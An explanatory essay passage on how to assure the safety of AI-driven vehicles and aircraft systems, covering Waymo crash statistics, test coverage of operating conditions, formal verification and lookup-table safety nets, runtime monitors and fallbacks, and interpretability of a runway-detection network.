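The best evidence for judging a system by its results now comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities and reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The table shows Waymo's own comparison of its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number expected if human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The totals in the first two rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

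| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 |
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 |
| Injury, pedestrian crash | 7 | 93 |
| Injury, cyclist crash | 9 | 65 |
| Injury, front-to-rear collision | 88 | 169 |

The figures for human drivers come from police reports of crashes on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. That adjustment is uncertain, but removing it would lower the expected number of pedestrian crashes from 93 to about 63, still nine times Waymo's total.

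Waymo's mileage is now close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that calculation is about deaths. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not show whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo had 68% fewer of the crashes people normally report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample.

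Jacobs sets out several limits of this comparison in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, which probably made Waymo's less severe. Waymo also had a higher share of its crashes in the dark than human drivers did. This may be because taxis do more of their driving at night, so a certifier thinking about Tempe would want the crash rate per mile in darkness.

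Even with these limits, the results are strong evidence that this fleet injures fewer people than human drivers would on the same streets. Obtaining them did not require anyone to explain the cars' individual braking decisions. They provide little evidence about other companies' cars. Those companies do not have to publish their driverless mileage, so researchers usually cannot calculate their crash rates.

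The data also arrived after the cars were on the road, whereas a drug trial comes before general use. Waymo describes its crash record as retrospective and uses a separate safety case to judge whether its cars are ready.

A fleet can also have a good average and still perform poorly in a rare situation. As a made-up example, suppose a fleet encounters someone crossing outside a crosswalk at night once every 100,000 miles. In 271 million miles it would have about 2,700 such encounters. If it hit nobody, the formula would give 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about one in 900 such encounters.

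### Covering the operating conditions

EASA wants applicants to show that their tests cover the whole operational design domain. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a way to do this and try it on VerticalCAS, a prototype that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Five variables describe an encounter: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the system's previous advice. The method works as follows:

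1. Divide each variable into ranges, called bins. This gives 55,296,000 combinations.
2. Ignore the previous advice and assume that the other aircraft flies level. This leaves 192,000.
3. Remove combinations that cannot lead to a near collision, and those in which the aircraft are already moving apart. This leaves 76,416.
4. Count the combinations that contain at least one test, and list the rest for further testing.

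Physics justifies part of the third step. An aircraft that can climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute can close a gap of at most 533 feet in ten seconds. If a near collision means passing within 100 feet, any aircraft more than about 633 feet above or below with ten seconds left is not a danger.

Stefani and colleagues applied the method to 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, which they had not designed for coverage. The data covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%, which shows that a large test set can still miss most combinations.

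Their claim to have kept every safety-relevant combination is too strong. The largest cut came from assuming that the other aircraft flies level, but real aircraft climb and descend. Removing combinations in which the aircraft are moving apart is also questionable, because bad advice could bring them back together. For example, the remaining combinations do not cover the case where a pilot is safely descending away from another aircraft and the network outputs "climb".

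Full coverage would not prove correct behaviour either. Stefani and colleagues point out that a combination counts as covered after one test, even if the network behaved incorrectly in that test.

Completeness is hard to achieve in complicated settings because each added variable multiplies the number of combinations. If ten factors, such as distance, walking speed, clothing and street lighting, describe a pedestrian crossing the road, and each has ten bins, there are ten billion combinations. Engineers can merge related factors but may lose a difference that matters. They also have to think of the factors first, which Uber's engineers had not done for people crossing outside crosswalks.

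### Proofs and lookup tables

A proof can cover every input in a range, not just a sample. The best-known example in aviation is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Engineers calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table, but the table was too large for aircraft computers, so researchers trained small networks to reproduce it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers used the program Reluplex to prove ten avoidance properties of early ACAS Xu networks. One such property might be that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

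Reluplex's computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Later methods handle larger networks, but Christensen and colleagues report that a comparison of methods for collision avoidance found none that was both complete and scalable. Proving ten properties also does not show whether the network gives the right advice in situations those properties don't cover.

Christensen and colleagues combine networks with lookup tables, a design they call a safety net. They train a network on every point in a grid of situations, compare its advice with the original table's at each one, and store the correct advice wherever the network is wrong. In use, the system checks the stored exceptions before it consults the network.

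They built safety nets for simplified horizontal and vertical systems, HCAS and VCAS. The networks alone matched the original tables at 99.65% of grid points for HCAS and 97.77% for VCAS. With the stored exceptions, both systems match the tables at every grid point. The guarantee does not cover situations between grid points, which the system rounds to the nearest grid point. An earlier project proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

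The safety nets take up 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 222.83 MiB for VCAS. Christensen and colleagues compare this with the 4 GiB or more that a table for the real system needs, but their simplified systems cover far fewer situations. A plain table with one byte of advice per grid point would take only about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, so in these demonstrations the networks save no memory over a table that gives the same advice. Christensen and colleagues estimate that better storage could shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, and the design might be more useful for the much larger real systems.

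The approach also requires knowing the correct answer for every input. In collision avoidance, a few numbers describe each encounter, so a table can list the correct answers. No such table exists for camera images, and nobody can write down a formula that separates images containing a pedestrian from all others. Proofs about image networks therefore tend to cover small changes to one picture, as the verified explanations do.

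### Monitors and simple fallbacks

When engineers cannot prove that a network is correct, they can add a program that checks for problems while the car is driving. An input monitor, for example, checks that conditions are within the operational design domain and might stop the car in heavy rain. It would not have helped in Tempe, where the car was inside its domain.

An output monitor looks for signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement among several networks. In Tempe, a monitor that slowed the car whenever an object near its path kept changing label might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. But such a monitor cannot detect a network that is consistently wrong, and networks trained on the same data may make the same mistake.

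A fallback controller takes over with a much simpler rule. For a car travelling at speed *v*, with a reaction time *t* and a braking deceleration *a*, the rule might be to brake when the distance to an object ahead falls to

*v × t + v² / 2a*

A car travelling at 45 mph needs about 39 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s². If the car always keeps its speed low enough to stop within its sensor's range, an engineer can prove that it will stop in time for a stationary object, provided that the sensor detects the object and the brakes work as expected. The proof doesn't cover someone who steps off the kerb 20 metres ahead.

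Fallbacks also have to be switched on. The Tempe car had the manufacturer's emergency braking system, but Uber had disabled it while Uber's software was driving. A monitor that often brakes for plastic bags will annoy passengers and may cause rear-end collisions, so the developer will be tempted to make it less sensitive or, like Uber, to delay the braking.

The benefit of a fallback is easy to overestimate because the fallback may fail in the same cases as the network. If a network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the fallback misses one in 100, together they miss one in 100,000 only if their failures are independent. If both use the same camera and both miss pedestrians in dark coats, the combined rate could be close to one in 1,000.

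### Looking inside a landing system

The aviation industry has a strong reason to want evidence from inside the network as well. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) gives the industry's target as at most one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. By the 3/p formula, showing this in flight would take three billion hours without a failure.

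Mechanistic interpretability means studying a network's internal numbers to work out what it computes. Valentin and colleagues applied it to an aircraft landing network, which locates the four corners of a runway in a photograph so that another program can work out the aircraft's position. They asked whether the network relies on the runway or on incidental features of the pictures, such as their colouring. Its training pictures came from a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two collections of satellite images.

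The network divides each picture into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. A very simple output layer then uses these numbers to locate the corners. Valentin and colleagues analysed them in four steps:

1. Find 512 recurring patterns in the numbers, so that a combination of at most eight patterns approximately describes any patch.
2. Measure how often each pattern appears in pictures from each of the four sources.
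3. Label the half of the patterns with the steadiest rates across sources "content", and the other half "style".
4. Score each pattern by how strongly the output layer responds to it, multiplied by its average strength over all patches.

The third step relies on the fact that all four sources show runways but each has its own look. In example pictures the researchers selected, content patterns responded to runway markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, while style patterns responded to features such as rendering flaws and background textures. Content patterns received 82% of the total score.

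That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a high score may mean only that content patterns are more common. Suppose there are four sources of equal size, equal numbers of content and style patterns, and an output layer that responds equally strongly to every pattern. If each content pattern appeared in 4% of patches from every source, and each style pattern in 4% of patches from just one source, their average rates would be 4% and 1%, and content would get 80% of the total. Yet a style pattern could matter just as much in pictures from the one source where it appears.

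The score also did not distinguish a better network from a worse one. Valentin and colleagues trained a second version that had not been pretrained on other images. Its typical error was 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9, and errors above two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres. Yet content patterns received 80% of its score, which was not significantly different from the first network's 82%.

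Valentin and colleagues also built a runtime monitor that rejects the network's answer if too few of the expected patterns are active. It needed only 34 of the 512 patterns, 78% of which were content patterns. Given one random picture with a runway and one without, it would rate the one with the runway higher about 96% of the time. The pictures without a runway were cropped from the same photographs to leave out all four runway corners. The test therefore shows that the monitor can usually detect when the runway is missing, but not that it can detect when the network has put the corners in the wrong place.

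A saliency map shows where in a single image the evidence was. It might be bright over the runway both for a network that uses the painted markings and for one that uses the way the simulator draws tarmac. The pattern analysis tries to separate these cases across the whole test set of 47,472 images. When the monitor rejects an image, an engineer can also look up which patterns were missing.

However, the method still has the problem of the trucks on dirt tracks. If trucks appeared on dirt tracks in all four sources, the track would count as content. Valentin and colleagues give the similar example of clear skies, which could be common to all their sources. They list several things that a certifier would still need:

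- a formal specification of which patterns should count as content for the task
- an analysis of how completely the 512 patterns cover what the network represents
- evidence that the results stay stable when someone retrains the network

They also want to remove individual patterns and measure the effect on the answer. Until someone does this, the analysis has the same weakness as an untested saliency map, because nobody has confirmed that the patterns cause the network's behavior. Their results come from only one task and one type of network.

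### A safety case for the pedestrian

Suppose a company wants to put an end-to-end driving network on the roads around Tempe. Its main claim might be that the car fails to brake in time for fewer than one in 1,000 people who cross far enough ahead for it to stop. The claim would cover mapped roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, without heavy rain or snow. The one-in-1,000 figure is made up. The table breaks this claim down.

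| Claim | Main evidence | What an explanation could add |
|---|---|---|
| The stated domain includes the crossings that really happen | Coverage analysis, accident records, road observations | A factor that nobody had listed |
| The car brakes often enough at those crossings | Staged crossings and simulations | Little, if the tests are representative |
| The network responds to the person and not to something nearby | Tests that change one thing at a time, analysis of internal patterns | A suspect for the next test |
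| A fallback brakes for many of the people the network misses | Proofs about the braking rule, tests with the network switched off | Little for a simple rule |
| The car stays safe after release and after updates | Fleet data, repeated tests, monitoring for new conditions | The cause of a failure, and other scenes with the same cause |

Staged tests make the second claim practical to test. By the 3/p formula, the company needs 3,000 independent crossings without a failure. If the car encounters such a crossing once every 100,000 miles, as in the earlier made-up example, it would have to drive 300 million miles to encounter that many on the road. Staged crossings can replace those miles only if they resemble real ones in the ways that affect the network's output. They also have to differ from one another, because filming the same dummy in the same coat 3,000 times would be closer to one test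 than to 3,000 independent ones.

An explanation is most useful to the certifier for the third claim. For example, an analysis of the network's internal patterns might suggest that the car brakes partly because the network detects the white stripes of a crosswalk. Testers could then stage the same crossing with and without stripes. If the car braked late without them, the company would have found the fault before release, and the evidence in the safety case would be the braking times. If it braked equally well, the explanation was probably wrong or unimportant, and the company would have lost a day of testing. The certifier would not have to trust the explanation in either case.

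Without an explanation, the company could try to find the same fault by varying every test condition it can think of. That works if someone thinks to vary the stripes. But if every staged crossing took place at a crosswalk, the test results would give no sign that the stripes mattered.

After a crash, the company needs to know which other crossings are unsafe. Fleet data might show that failures have become more common, but engineers would have to find the cause before deciding whether to withdraw the cars at night, on one road or everywhere. They could start by rerunning the recording with parts of the scene changed, and a faithful explanation would help them choose which parts to change.

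The family of the person who died would have a different use for the explanation. Even if the company showed them accurate evidence of 3,000 successful tests and an excellent fleet record, they still would not know why the car had failed to brake for her.
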